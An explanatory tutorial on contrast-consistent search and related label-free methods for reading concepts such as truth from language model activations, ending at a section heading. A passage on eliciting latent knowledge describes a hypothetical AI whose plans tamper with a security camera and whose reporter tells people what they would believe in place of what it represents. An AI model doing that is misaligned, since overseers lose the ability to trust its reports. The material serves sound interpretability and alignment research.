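# Finding concept representations in neural network activations with contrastive property tests

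## Reading a concept from a network without labelled examples

A neural network that processes the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" computes many intermediate numbers. Some simple function of those numbers may track a concept, such as whether the sentence is true. Researchers usually find such a function by collecting example inputs, having people label them, and fitting a function that reproduces the labels. Contrastive property tests replace the labels with a rule that the concept must obey, such as that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. A researcher writes sets of inputs to which the rule applies, then searches for a function of the network's internal numbers whose values on those inputs obey the rule. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known of these methods, contrast-consistent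 search (CCS), which looks for truth in language models.

### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these lists one layer at a time. The activations are the numbers the network computes at a given layer and token position while processing an input. Each combination of layer and position has its own list, so anyone who studies activations has to specify both.

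*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, a model with 32 layers. At each token position, every layer adds its output to a running list of 4,096 numbers. Recording the list after each layer for a twelve-token sentence therefore yields 384 lists, or about 1.6 million numbers.

Position matters because models that generate text from left to right compute each token's activations from only that token and the ones before it. The activations at "Dolphins" cannot depend on whether the next words are "are birds" or "are mammals". Only the last token's activations can depend on the whole sentence, so researchers usually look there for properties of the sentence as a whole. Burns and colleagues used the last token in the last layer by default.

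### Concepts as directions

A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and many researchers suspect that some concepts correspond to directions in that space. The classic evidence comes from older networks that assign one list of numbers to each word. Subtracting the list for "queen" from the list for "king" gives close to the same result as subtracting the list for "woman" from the list for "man", so moving in the same direction seems to change the gender of either word.

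Researchers still dispute how far this generalises. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the idea, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some features are. The strong version is false, because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is safe to accept, but under it, finding a direction for gender doesn't guarantee finding one for truth.

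A small change in how a feature is defined can also change whether researchers find a direction for it. One network in the survey was trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear functions of its activations distinguished black stones from white ones, the distinction a human spectator would have tried first, with only 62–75% accuracy. They distinguished the stones of the player about to move from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a direction only makes sense relative to a particular model, layer, definition of the feature and dataset. They list truthfulness among the features for which researchers have reported a direction, in Meta's Llama 2 models, so there is some reason to search for one.

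### Linear probes

A readout is a simple function from activations to a value. For a yes-or-no concept the standard choice is

p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

x is the list of activations, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The dot product w·x multiplies matching entries and adds the results, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function σ squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1 to give p. The weights w are the direction, because p changes when x moves along w but not when x moves at right angles to it.

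Suppose a toy network has only three activations, and for some sentence they are x = (2, −1, 0.5). If the readout has weights w = (0.8, 0.3, −1.0) and bias b = 0.1, then w·x = 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, adding b gives 0.9, and σ(0.9) is about 0.71. If the readout is meant to track truth, it gives this sentence about a 71% probability of being true.

When a researcher fits w and b to data and leaves the network unchanged, the readout is called a probe. In ordinary supervised probing, the data are inputs labelled 1 if they have the property and 0 if they lack it. The loss is −ln(p) for each input labelled 1 and −ln(1 − p) for each input labelled 0. The toy sentence would have a loss of 0.34 if its label were 1 and 1.24 if its label were 0. The fitting procedure adjusts w and b to minimise the average loss. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this method on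 labelled sentences, with activations from the last token and an extra penalty that keeps the weights small.

Probes are a familiar tool. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) traces them back to language research in 2015, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026) compares several probe designs for practical use in Google's Gemini models.

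### What the labels record

Supervised probing needs someone who can supply the labels. Sharkey and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of human effort and only works for concepts that people can define precisely enough to build a good dataset. When people do know the answers, labels can make a probe more accurate. In tests by Burns and colleagues, a supervised probe was about 12 percentage points more accurate than CCS.

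When people label statements as true or false, they record what they believe. Their beliefs are nearly always correct for easy questions but may be wrong for hard ones, and a probe fitted to mistaken labels can reproduce the mistakes.

The standard illustration comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system chooses its actions by predicting what the security camera will show. Some plans protect the diamond, but the predicted footage looks just as good for plans that swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation.

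Now suppose the developers train an add-on, which Christiano and colleagues call a reporter, to answer "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state. They train it on answers from people who watched the footage. Two different kinds of reporter would do well. One, a "direct translator", converts what the predictor has computed about the diamond into an answer. The other, a "human simulator", predicts what a person watching the footage would say. Both give the same answer wherever people are correct, so those examples don't favour either one. The human simulator fits the remaining examples better because it reproduces people's errors.

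Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since proved versions of both points. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every agent that performs optimally in all circumstances under that feedback will simulate the evaluator. Even with perfect feedback during training, a training procedure with no preference among equally capable agents may produce the simulator, as long as the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside the training data.

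These theorems concern training that depends only on an agent's behaviour, so they don't rule out looking at activations. But the same ambiguity can arise with a supervised probe through its labels. If one direction in the activations tracks what is true and another tracks what people would say is true, labels written by people fit the second at least as well as the first.

For other concepts, researchers have no labels at all. In *Searching for a model's concepts by their shape*, Kaarel Hänni gives the example of utilities, which are numbers representing how good each outcome is. Researchers might have good reason to think that a network assigns utilities but no idea what those utilities are. A network's own beliefs pose a similar problem. To label sentences by whether the network represents them as true, rather than whether they are true, a researcher would already need a way to read the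 network's beliefs, which is what the labels were supposed to help find.

### Two sentences about dolphins

Hänni uses the pair "Dolphins are birds" and "Dolphins are not birds". Someone who had never heard of dolphins could still say that exactly one of these is true, because that follows from the meaning of truth and negation. The same is true of "The number of fish in the Atlantic this morning was even" and its negation, which nobody will ever be able to label.

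We can use a fact of this kind to test a readout. Suppose the toy activations above, which gave 0.71, belong to "Dolphins are birds", and that "Dolphins are not birds" produces x = (−1, 0.5, 0.4). The same w and b then give σ(−0.95), or about 0.28. The two values add up to 0.99, very close to the required total of 1 for a statement and its negation. A readout that gave 0.71 and 0.80 would fail the test, and we could tell without knowing whether dolphins are birds.

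The whole procedure has four steps:

1. State a contrastive property, which is an equation that the concept's values must satisfy across a small set of related inputs. Here it is negation consistency: the probabilities of a statement and of its negation add up to one.
2. Write contrast tuples, which are sets of related inputs for testing the property. The two dolphin sentences form a tuple with two members, or a contrast pair.
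3. Turn the property into a loss, a number that measures how far a readout's values are from satisfying it, summed over all the tuples. Squaring the gap gives 0.0001 for the readout that passed and 0.26 for the one that failed.
4. Search for the w and b that make this property loss small, again leaving the network unchanged.

This approach removes the need to know which sentence in each pair is true, but it still requires human judgement. Someone has to choose the property and write the sentences, and Sharkey and colleagues note that even CCS needs datasets with clear positive and negative cases.

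### From latent knowledge to any concept

This line of work began with the diamond example in a report by Christiano and colleagues, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in December 2021. ARC's announcement described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The report treated this as a worst-case problem, so one plausible story of how a training method could fail was enough to reject it. The report did not formally define what a network "knows" and relied on examples where the answer seemed clear.

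A year later, Burns and colleagues took the opposite approach and studied what could be read from existing language models. They found that CCS answered yes-or-no questions about 4 percentage points more accurately, on average, than the models did when asked directly.

In an essay that accompanied the paper, Burns explained why a method without labels might matter more than that margin suggests. Human feedback works on claims that people can check, but it fails when a model's knowledge exceeds theirs. A method that doesn't use human answers has no such built-in limit, and its success on questions whose answers people know is some evidence that it will work on questions whose answers they don't. Burns also gave reasons to expect such a method to work: networks learn features that are useful for prediction, truth is plausibly one of them, such features are often directions, and truth has a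 logical structure that few other features share.

Burns acknowledged a gap in the argument. Even if the method does not depend on how hard a question is, the network's activations might. Present models might represent little more than what a person would call true, while a more capable model might represent both that and its own estimate of what is true. Success on present models would then be weaker evidence that the method works on more capable ones. Burns also made clear that the paper had not shown that language models have beliefs in any strong sense.

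Hänni and five collaborators then extended the approach beyond truth. Their post, from the winter 2022 cohort of the research training programme SERI MATS, treats CCS as one instance of a recipe for finding any concept that obeys known relations. Utilities are a natural candidate, since the utility of a gamble should follow from the utilities of its possible outcomes. Hänni compares the recipe to Ramsification, a device from the philosophy of science that assigns a theory's undefined terms, such as "electron" and "charge", whatever meanings make the theory as true as possible. Some contrived meanings will probably do this as well as the natural ones, so Hänni suggested looking only among the features that a trained network has learned, reasoning that a network that has to do useful work will mostly contain sensible concepts. Apart from earlier work such as CCS, nobody had yet run the experiments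 the post proposed.

Later results have been mixed at best. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of label-free methods, including CCS, on datasets designed to resemble realistic conditions and found that none performed reliably.

The toy readout shows part of the reason. It passed the dolphin test with a sum of 0.99, yet it gave the higher probability to "Dolphins are birds". Reversing the sign of every weight and of b changes the values to 0.29 and 0.72, which add up to 1.01. This reversed readout gets dolphins right, but its loss is the same. A readout that tracked popular opinion could score just as well as either. A search can therefore succeed by its own measure without settling the most important question, which is what it has found.

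## From a verbal property to an equation and a loss

The dolphin test turned a fact about truth into a number that a computer can minimise. Hänni's post sets out how to do the same for any concept, or for several at once, starting from a description in ordinary language. For CCS, the description requires negation consistency and also that one sentence in each pair get a value close to 0.

### Concepts, tuples and equations

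In the post, a concept is a function c that assigns a value to every input the network can take. For truth, the inputs are sentences and the values are numbers between 0 and 1. Other concepts need other kinds of value, such as a real number for the horizontal position of the main object in a picture, or a point on a sphere for the direction of gravity relative to the picture. The researcher only has to know how some of c's values relate to each other.

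A contrastive property expresses such a relation in three parts:

- **An index set I**, which names the places in a tuple. For negation consistency, I = {positive, negative}.
- **A finite set T of contrast tuples**, each of which puts one input in every place.
- **An equation E**, which the concept's values must satisfy on every tuple in T. For negation consistency, E is v(negative) = 1 − v(positive).

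Hänni gives three example tuples for negation consistency. One contains "2+2 is 4" and "2+2 is not 4", another contains the two dolphin sentences, and the last contains "Utilitarianism is incorrect" and "Utilitarianism is correct". The last pair doesn't use the word "not", and one can write it without knowing whether utilitarianism is correct.

Some properties don't fit this form naturally. For example, "The concept is not the same for every input" is about a whole collection of inputs. A researcher could put every input into one tuple and write any condition as an equation on it, but equations on small tuples are much easier to write and check.

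### From the equation to a loss

To get a loss, move everything in E to one side, so that the equation reads r = 0. The quantity r is called the residual. For negation consistency, r = 1 − v(positive) − v(negative). Then replace the concept's unknown values with the values f(x) that a readout f gives, square the residual, and add up the squares:

L(p) = Σ r², summed over all the tuples t in T.

This is the property loss for a contrastive property p. Here is how it works out for an invented readout on the three pairs:

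| Pair | First value | Second value | r | r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2+2 is 4 / is not 4 | 0.95 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Dolphins are birds / are not birds | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Utilitarianism is incorrect / is correct | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.15 | 0.0225 |

The property loss is 0.0251, and about 90% of it comes from the utilitarianism pair.

*How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) shows that squaring r follows from a more general idea. The paper measures how incoherent a set of probabilities is by its distance from the nearest set that obeys the laws of probability. For example, the readout gave the dolphin sentences 0.71 and 0.80. The nearest two numbers that add up to 1 are 0.455 and 0.545, so each value moves by 0.255. If distance is defined as twice the sum of the squared changes, it comes to 0.26, which is exactly r². The same holds for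 any other pair.

Other definitions of distance give other losses. One option is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With it, the same gap gives a larger loss when the probabilities are extreme. The pairs (0.51, 0.51) and (0.98, 0.04) both add up to 1.02, so they have the same squared residual, but the divergence is nearly nine times larger for the second pair.

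A search can use several properties at once. The researcher gives each one a weight λ(p) that reflects its importance, and the total loss is

L = Σ λ(p) L(p), summed over all the properties p.

If an equation relates several concepts, the search looks for one readout per concept and adjusts them all together.

### Ruling out constants and complicated readouts

A readout that gives 0.5 to every sentence satisfies negation consistency perfectly. It would score better than the readout in the table, although it carries no information.

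One solution is to add a loss term for the property that the concept varies. Hänni uses the negative of the variance, which is the average squared distance between the readout's values and their mean. The six values in the table have a mean of 0.53 and a variance of 0.077. If both terms have a weight of 1, the readout's total loss is 0.025 − 0.077 = −0.052. This is lower than the constant readout's total loss, which is 0 because both of its terms are 0.

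The outcome depends on the weights. If the variance term had a weight of 0.1, the total would be 0.017 and the constant readout would again have the lower loss. The number of pairs matters too, because the property loss is a sum over tuples while the variance is an average over inputs. With 300 pairs like these, the property loss would be about 2.5 and the variance would still be 0.077. Burns and colleagues avoid this by averaging over pairs, and they rule out the constant readout with a confidence term instead of a variance term.

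Another kind of term penalizes complicated readouts. A common choice is an L1 penalty, which sums the absolute values of the weights in w and so favours readouts that use few activations. This penalty depends on the readout's parameters, whereas negation consistency and variance depend only on the values the readout gives. Those two terms are therefore the same for a simple readout and a convoluted one that gives the same values.

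### Features and candidate readouts

Ideally, the search would range over the network's real features, the natural units in which the network does its computation. Hänni describes a feature as a composition f(x) = h(g(x)), where g takes an input to the network's activations and h is some simple function of those activations, but admits to having no full definition and no procedure for listing a network's features.

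If someone had such a list, the search would be easy. They could compute the loss for each feature and keep the feature with the lowest loss. They would still need the properties, because the list wouldn't show which feature detects dog snouts and which one tracks truth.

Without a list of features, researchers search a smooth family of candidates, which the post calls prefeatures. For a linear probe, the family contains σ(w·x + b) for every w and b. Gradient descent starts from one choice of w and b and repeatedly makes small changes that lower the loss. For this to work, small changes to the parameters must cause small changes in the loss, a structure that a list of separate features lacks.

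The family also contains a great many candidates that are not features. Two sigmoid values add up to 1 exactly when the weighted sums inside them add up to 0, so each contrast pair puts one linear condition on w and b. A network with 4,096 activations gives the probe 4,097 adjustable numbers. A thousand pairs therefore leave at least 3,097 dimensions of exact solutions, whatever the sentences are about. More pairs reduce this freedom, but when the search is over candidates, a perfect score can be very weak evidence that a candidate is a feature.

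*ActivationReasoning* (2025) comes closer to a usable list. It uses sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite activations in terms of a dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The method collects concepts from this dictionary and then applies logical rules to them. A contrastive search instead uses logic to identify the concepts.

### Labels as a special case

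Supervised probing can be written the same way. Suppose a researcher has labelled input x with the value y. The index set has one member, the only tuple is (x), and the equation is v = y. The residual is f(x) − y, and summing its square over all labelled examples gives the loss of ordinary least-squares regression. Each label counts as a separate property, whereas negation consistency counts as one property however many pairs the researcher writes.

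A single loss can also combine labels and relations. Hänni connects this to two philosophical theories of truth. According to the coherence theory, beliefs are true if they fit together, which is what a search that uses only logical relations looks for. According to the correspondence theory, beliefs are true if they match the world, and a label such as "2+2=4 is true" adds a constraint of that kind.

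Counting properties in this way supports an argument about description length, the amount of information needed to single something out. If a network had 65,536 features and a researcher began with no reason to prefer any of them, singling one out would take 16 bits, since 2¹⁶ = 65,536. A more prominent feature would have a higher starting probability and need fewer bits. Hänni argues that if a few short properties are enough to identify a concept, then the concept has a short description given what the network has learned, so it must be very natural for the network. A probe that needs thousands of labels provides much weaker evidence of this, because the labels supply so much information.

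Hänni concedes that a few labels might sometimes be enough. In the toy case, 16 labels would be enough if each one eliminated half of the remaining features. The number of properties is also a crude measure of information, since a single property can be hard to state and may need thousands of carefully written tuples. And the argument only applies once the properties single out the concept. Negation consistency can't distinguish the dolphin readout from its reverse, so finding either one with that property alone doesn't show that it is natural.

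### Ramsification and contrived meanings

The idea that relations can fix what a word refers to predates neural networks. In 1929 the philosopher Frank Ramsey considered scientific theories that introduce words for things nobody can observe. His method, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) explains, replaces each new word with a variable and then states that there are things the variables can stand for that make the whole theory true.

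Suppose we have a miniature theory that electrons have charge, things with charge tickle you, and electrons cause lightning. Ramsey's version would be "There are properties A and B such that everything with A has B, things with B tickle you, and things with A cause lightning." "Tickle" and "lightning" keep their usual meanings. The corresponding statement for truth is that there is some function t for which t(Q) + t(not Q) = 1 for every sentence Q.

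David Lewis, in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), turned this into a way of defining the new words. If exactly one set of things makes the theory true, the words refer to those things. If nothing comes close, they refer to nothing, as happened with "phlogiston", the substance chemists once thought burning released. If something comes close enough, Lewis was willing to say the words refer to whatever comes closest. A search for a readout nearly always falls into this last case, since real activations rarely satisfy an equation exactly. Ramsification in Hänni's sense allows for this error because it requires only the best fit.

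A theory is difficult to interpret when several different sets of things satisfy it. Lewis decided in 1970 that the terms of such a theory refer to nothing, but he thought scientists could reasonably hope that good theories would avoid the problem. For truth and negation, the problem is unavoidable if any function can count as a meaning. For each pair of a sentence and its negation, we can toss a coin to decide which gets 1 and which gets 0. The resulting function satisfies negation consistency perfectly and has a high variance. A thousand pairs allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such functions, and hardly any of them have much to do with truth.

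In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), Lewis discussed an extreme version of this problem, which he credited to Hilary Putnam and, before him, to M. H. A. Newman. If every word in a language is open to interpretation at once, there are so many contrived meanings to choose from that almost any theory can be interpreted as true of almost any world. Lewis's preferred solution was that some things are more eligible to be meanings than others. An object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe is a poor candidate because its boundaries don't follow natural divisions. The right interpretation balances the eligibility of the meanings it assigns against how true it makes the theory.

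Hänni's proposal to search only among a network's learned features has the same structure, with the learned features in place of the eligible meanings. This restriction should exclude the coin-toss functions, since there is little reason for a network to store them.

Lewis also explained why such a limit has to apply to the meanings themselves. Adding the sentence "electrons are a natural kind" to the theory wouldn't help, because "natural kind" could get a contrived meaning too. Similarly, a penalty on a readout's weights restricts the readout directly, which another equation on its values can't do because a contrived readout could satisfy that equation too.

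This solution works only to the extent that what is natural for the network matches what the researcher has in mind. For example, a feature for popular opinion could be just as natural for a network as one for truth. Researchers also still usually search over candidates, so the limit they impose is looser than the one the argument requires.

### Modus ponens as a loss

Negation is only one of the relations that constrain truth. Hänni proposes looking for a readout that is consistent with every inference rule of a formal logic. With suitable axioms, propositional logic needs only one rule, modus ponens, which derives Q from P and "if P then Q".

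When every sentence has a value of exactly 0 or 1, coherence requires that negation consistency holds, that the axioms get 1, and that a rule's conclusion gets 1 whenever its premises all do. An assignment that meets these conditions for every sentence describes a logically possible situation in which exactly the sentences with value 1 are true. A researcher can't check every sentence, but can check the conditions on a finite set of tuples.

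A probe gives values between 0 and 1, so the rule needs a version that works for those. Modus ponens fails only if P is true, "if P then Q" is true and Q is false. At least one of P, "if P then Q" and "not Q" therefore has to be false, which suggests the equation

min(t(P), t(P → Q), 1 − t(Q)) = 0.

Let P be "Fido is a dog" and Q be "Fido is a mammal". Suppose a readout gives 0.9 to P, 0.8 to "If Fido is a dog, then Fido is a mammal", and 0.3 to Q. The residual is the smallest of 0.9, 0.8 and 1 − 0.3, which is 0.7, and the loss is 0.7² = 0.49. The residual is never negative, so a researcher could also use it as the loss without squaring it.

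Hänni was unsure how best to extend the rule to intermediate values. A drawback of this version is that it counts reasonable uncertainty as a violation and pushes values towards 0 and 1. For example, if the value of Q is raised to 0.75, the residual is 0.25 and the loss is 0.0625, but the three values are consistent as probabilities. When "if P then Q" is taken to be false only if P is true and Q is false, that combination has a probability of 0.2. P and Q are then both true with a probability of 0.7, and the probability of Q can be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8.

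Language models may also process complicated sentences incorrectly, or treat "if" differently from how the logic defines it. Hänni suggests starting with a small set of rules and sentences, such as claims that a famous building's height lies between two numbers, combined with "and" and "or". The proposal was untried in the post, and Hänni warned that the framework might lead to nothing in practice.

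### Full probabilistic coherence

If t(Q) is a probability, there is a more principled choice of equations. An assignment of probabilities to sentences is coherent if some single probability distribution over possible situations produces all of them. Provided that logically equivalent sentences get the same value, three conditions are enough to guarantee this:

- t(Q) = t(Q and R) + t(Q and not R) for all sentences Q and R.
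- Every sentence that is true by logic alone gets 1.
- Every contradiction gets 0.

All three conditions are contrastive properties. The first uses tuples with three places, and the other two use tuples with one. Together they imply negation consistency, because when Q is true by logic alone, the first condition becomes 1 = t(R) + t(not R).

Unlike negation consistency, the first condition, a rule about "and", can in principle tell a readout from its reversed version without any labels. Suppose a readout gives 0.6 to "It will rain", 0.4 to "It will rain and be warm" and 0.2 to "It will rain and not be warm". The residual is 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0. The reversed readout gives 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so its residual is −1 and its loss is 1. The condition also excludes the readout that always gives 0.5, which has a residual of −0.5.

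Some laws of probability are inequalities, so they don't directly have the form r = 0. For example, the probability of Q must be at least t(P) + t(P → Q) − 1. Hess and Levine's measure handles both equations and inequalities because it depends only on the distance to the nearest coherent set of values. For the Fido values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the nearest coherent values are about 0.77, 0.67 and 0.43. The loss is 0.107, using the same definition of distance that reproduced the squared residual for negation. If Q gets 0.75 instead, the inequality holds and the loss is 0.

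A coherent readout can still be uninformative. For example, it could treat every simple sentence as an independent coin toss, giving 0.5 to each one and 0.25 to any conjunction of two unrelated ones. This readout would obey the laws of probability but wouldn't help distinguish true sentences from false ones. Hess and Levine therefore keep a separate term that rewards decisive readouts. They propose several options for this term, because it isn't obvious what should replace the CCS confidence term when a tuple has more than two members. One option is to take the most uncertain probability distribution that fits the readout's corrected values and add its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to the loss.

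### Too many relations or too few

Each property added to the search is an assumption about the network, so it may not be best to include every law the concept obeys. A network might represent truth well for simple sentences but have no feature that follows the laws of probability through long chains of "and" and "if". Hänni warns that a search with too many relations or labels can fail because it is looking for something that doesn't exist inside the model. With too few, other features may fit just as well.

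Lewis described the same trade-off for scientific theories. When a theory is stronger, it's less likely that several things satisfy it but more likely that nothing does. In a search over activations, it's hard to tell why nothing satisfies the equations. If the loss stays high, the network may lack the concept, one of the equations may be wrong for that network, or the concept may not be a linear function of the activations at the chosen layer.

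Hänni advises thinking, before the search, about what else could plausibly get a low loss, and adding a property that the intended concept satisfies and the rival violates. The search can succeed only if the concept is roughly the most natural thing that satisfies all the properties together. An added property can also exclude the direction being sought. For example, the rule about "and" excludes the reversed readout, but it also excludes the network's truth direction if that direction works for "It will rain" and fails for "It will rain and be warm".

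## Writing contrast tuples that test the intended property

The feature a search finds depends on the sentences as much as on the equation, because any feature that reliably takes opposite values on the two members of a contrast pair can satisfy negation consistency. Ideally, the members would differ only in whether they are true, but they also have to differ in wording because a network computes the same activations for identical texts. The practical problem is to keep the search from finding the difference in wording instead of the difference in truth.

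### Two ways to build a pair

One way to write a contrast pair is to insert "not" into a statement. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) did this for statements on six topics, turning "The Spanish word 'dos' means 'enemy'" into "The Spanish word 'dos' does not mean 'enemy'". Both sentences end in a full stop, so a researcher can read the activations at the same final token in each.

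The other way is to give the same question two opposite answers. Burns and colleagues ended one member with "Yes" and the other with "No", or used labels that suited the task, such as "Positive" and "Negative" for film reviews. This works for inputs that have no simple negation, such as a long review. The wording around the input comes from a prompt template, a fixed text with gaps to fill. A template for reviews might have a gap for the review, then the question "Is this review positive or negative?", then a gap for one of the two labels. Burns and colleagues used 8 to 13 templates for each dataset because results can depend on the wording.

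The drawback is that each member now ends in a different word, and researchers usually read the activations at the last token. Canavan and colleagues built their pairs by adding "Yes" or "No" to "Is [claim] true?", and they think the added word probably accounts for most of the difference between the two sets of activations.

### The readout that detects "Yes"

A readout that gives 1 to every text ending in "Yes" and 0 to every text ending in "No" marks "Yes" as the correct answer to every question. It still satisfies negation consistency perfectly, because its values add up to 1 on every pair. The CCS confidence term doesn't exclude it either, because those values are as confident as possible.

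On pairs of statements and their negations, a readout that detects "not" does as well as one that detects the intended property, and it is easy to find. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that probes on the middle layers of several language models identified with perfect accuracy whether a sentence was negated.

The standard remedy is to subtract averages. Burns and colleagues compute μ⁺, the mean activations of all the "Yes" members, and μ⁻, the mean activations of all the "No" members. They then subtract μ⁺ from each "Yes" member and μ⁻ from each "No" member. Suppose a toy network has two activations. The first depends on the final word and the second on truth:

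| Question | With "Yes" | With "No" | "Yes" after subtraction | "No" after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | (5, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Are dolphins birds? | (5, −1) | (1, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) |

The means are μ⁺ = (5, 0) and μ⁻ = (1, 0). Before the subtraction, a readout with w = (4, 0) and b = −12 is nearly perfect, giving about 0.9997 to both "Yes" members and 0.0003 to both "No" members. After the subtraction, the first activation is 0 everywhere, so it can't distinguish "Yes" members from "No" members. The second activation is unchanged, so a readout that uses it still gets a low loss.

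### What mean subtraction leaves behind

The example works because "Yes" has the same effect in every pair. Suppose we add a second template, in which the first activation is 4 after "Yes" and 2 after "No". If both templates contribute equally many pairs, the activation's mean is 4.5 after "Yes" and 1.5 after "No". Subtracting these means leaves 0.5 and −0.5 in the first template and −0.5 and 0.5 in the second. The values in each pair are again equal and opposite, so a readout with a large weight on this activation gets a low loss, even though it detects "Yes" in one template and "No" in the other.

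Burns and colleagues avoid this by computing separate means for each template. But the same problem arises whenever "Yes" has a different effect on two kinds of questions, such as those about films and those about rivers. Researchers can only compute separate means for differences they have thought of, so later work tries to find such groups of questions automatically.

Mean subtraction can also remove too much. If the right answer to every question were "Yes", then truth and the final word would vary together, and subtracting the means would remove both. Burns and colleagues used known labels to balance their datasets so that each answer was right equally often. Some questions can be balanced without labels. For a question such as "Is the Nile longer than the Thames?", a researcher can toss a coin to decide which river comes first, so that about half of the correct answers are "Yes".

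Finally, the two groups can still have different distributions after the subtraction makes their means equal. A linear readout has trouble separating them because its weighted sum has the same average for both groups, but a nonlinear readout can use differences in spread or shape.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, saw mean subtraction fail in practice. They applied CCS to LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer model from Meta, using simple statements about science and companies paired with their negations. They subtracted each group's mean and divided by its standard deviation. Their probe was a small neural network with one hidden layer, though they report similar outcomes from the other methods they tried:

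| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average value, affirmative | Average value, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| Fourth from last | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| Eighth from last | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

These losses are very low compared with the CCS loss of 0.25 for a readout that always gives 0.5. But the accuracy is close to chance. The lowest possible score is 50%, because CCS accuracy is the accuracy of either the readout or its reverse, whichever is higher. In the first two rows, the probe had learned to detect negation.

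The two right-hand columns provide a check that needs no labels. If about half of the statements in each group are true, a readout for truth should average about 0.5 in both. The first two probes fail this check badly. The third comes much closer, but its accuracy is no better than chance, so passing the check is only weak evidence that a probe detects truth.

### Does "not" reverse the truth feature?

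So far we have assumed that the network has a feature for truth and that adding "not" reverses it. If "not" doesn't reverse it, the right readout will fail the test. Levinstein and Herrmann examined this by training supervised probes, which were small neural networks, with a method that Azaria and Mitchell published in 2023. They trained the probes on labelled affirmative statements about several topics, then tested them on affirmative and negated statements from a topic left out of training. One negated statement was "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

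Negating the science statements cut accuracy from 81–83% to 37–41%, depending on the layer. About half of the negated statements were true, so a probe that had learned nothing relevant would have scored about 50%. The lower scores mean the probes tended to classify true negations as false and false ones as true. The researchers then added the affirmative science statements and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data, but accuracy on the negated science statements rose only to 53–60%. They concluded that the original probes had probably found a feature that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences but isn't truth.

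Bürger and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. They call whether a sentence is affirmative or negated its polarity, and they propose that activations contain two directions related to truth. One, t_G, is a general truth direction. The other, t_P, is sensitive to polarity: true statements lie further along it than false ones when both are affirmative, but less far along it when both are negated. Their formula for the activations of statement j in dataset i is

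a_ij ≈ μ_i + τ_ij t_G + τ_ij p_i t_P.

τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. μ_i is the mean of the dataset. The affirmative and negated versions of a topic count as separate datasets, so subtracting μ_i is the same operation as the mean subtraction above.

| Statement | τ (amount of t_G) | τp (amount of t_P) |
|---|---|---|
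| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 |

The last column gives the truth value each sentence would have without its "not". It depends only on whether Paris belongs with the country mentioned.

The formula explains the poor results on negated statements. Suppose a readout responds to t_G with strength g and to t_P with strength k, so that its weighted sum is τ(g + kp). For affirmative statements the sum is τ(g + k), so a probe trained only on those can get the right answers whenever g + k is positive. For negated statements the sum is τ(g − k), which has the wrong sign if k is larger than g.

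The formula gives the affirmative member of a contrast pair a weighted sum of τ(g + k). The negated member has the opposite truth value, so its weighted sum is −τ(g − k). The two add up to 2τk. Negation consistency with b = 0 requires this total to be zero, so k must be 0. In this idealised case, pairs built with "not" exclude the polarity-sensitive direction and keep the general one, without any labels.

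Bürger and colleagues tested the formula on activations from layer 12 of an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They estimated both directions from labelled statements on five topics and tested them on the sixth. Using t_G to classify statements worked well for both affirmative and negated ones, while t_P was accurate for affirmative statements but wrong about nearly every negated one. The researchers also used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. In activations averaged to isolate truth, the first two components accounted for more than 60% of the variance and lay close to t_G and t_P. Adding sentences with "and" and "or" didn't produce a third major component.

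CCS did much better here than in Levinstein and Herrmann's experiment. On unseen topics, with pairs built by inserting "not", it reached 82% accuracy, against about 94% for two supervised methods. Its results also varied more from run to run, with a standard deviation of nearly 6 points, against less than 1 for the supervised methods. This shows that "not" pairs can work, but the two experiments used different models, layers and data, so we can't tell from them why CCS succeeded in one and failed in the other.

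### The network, the layer and the probe

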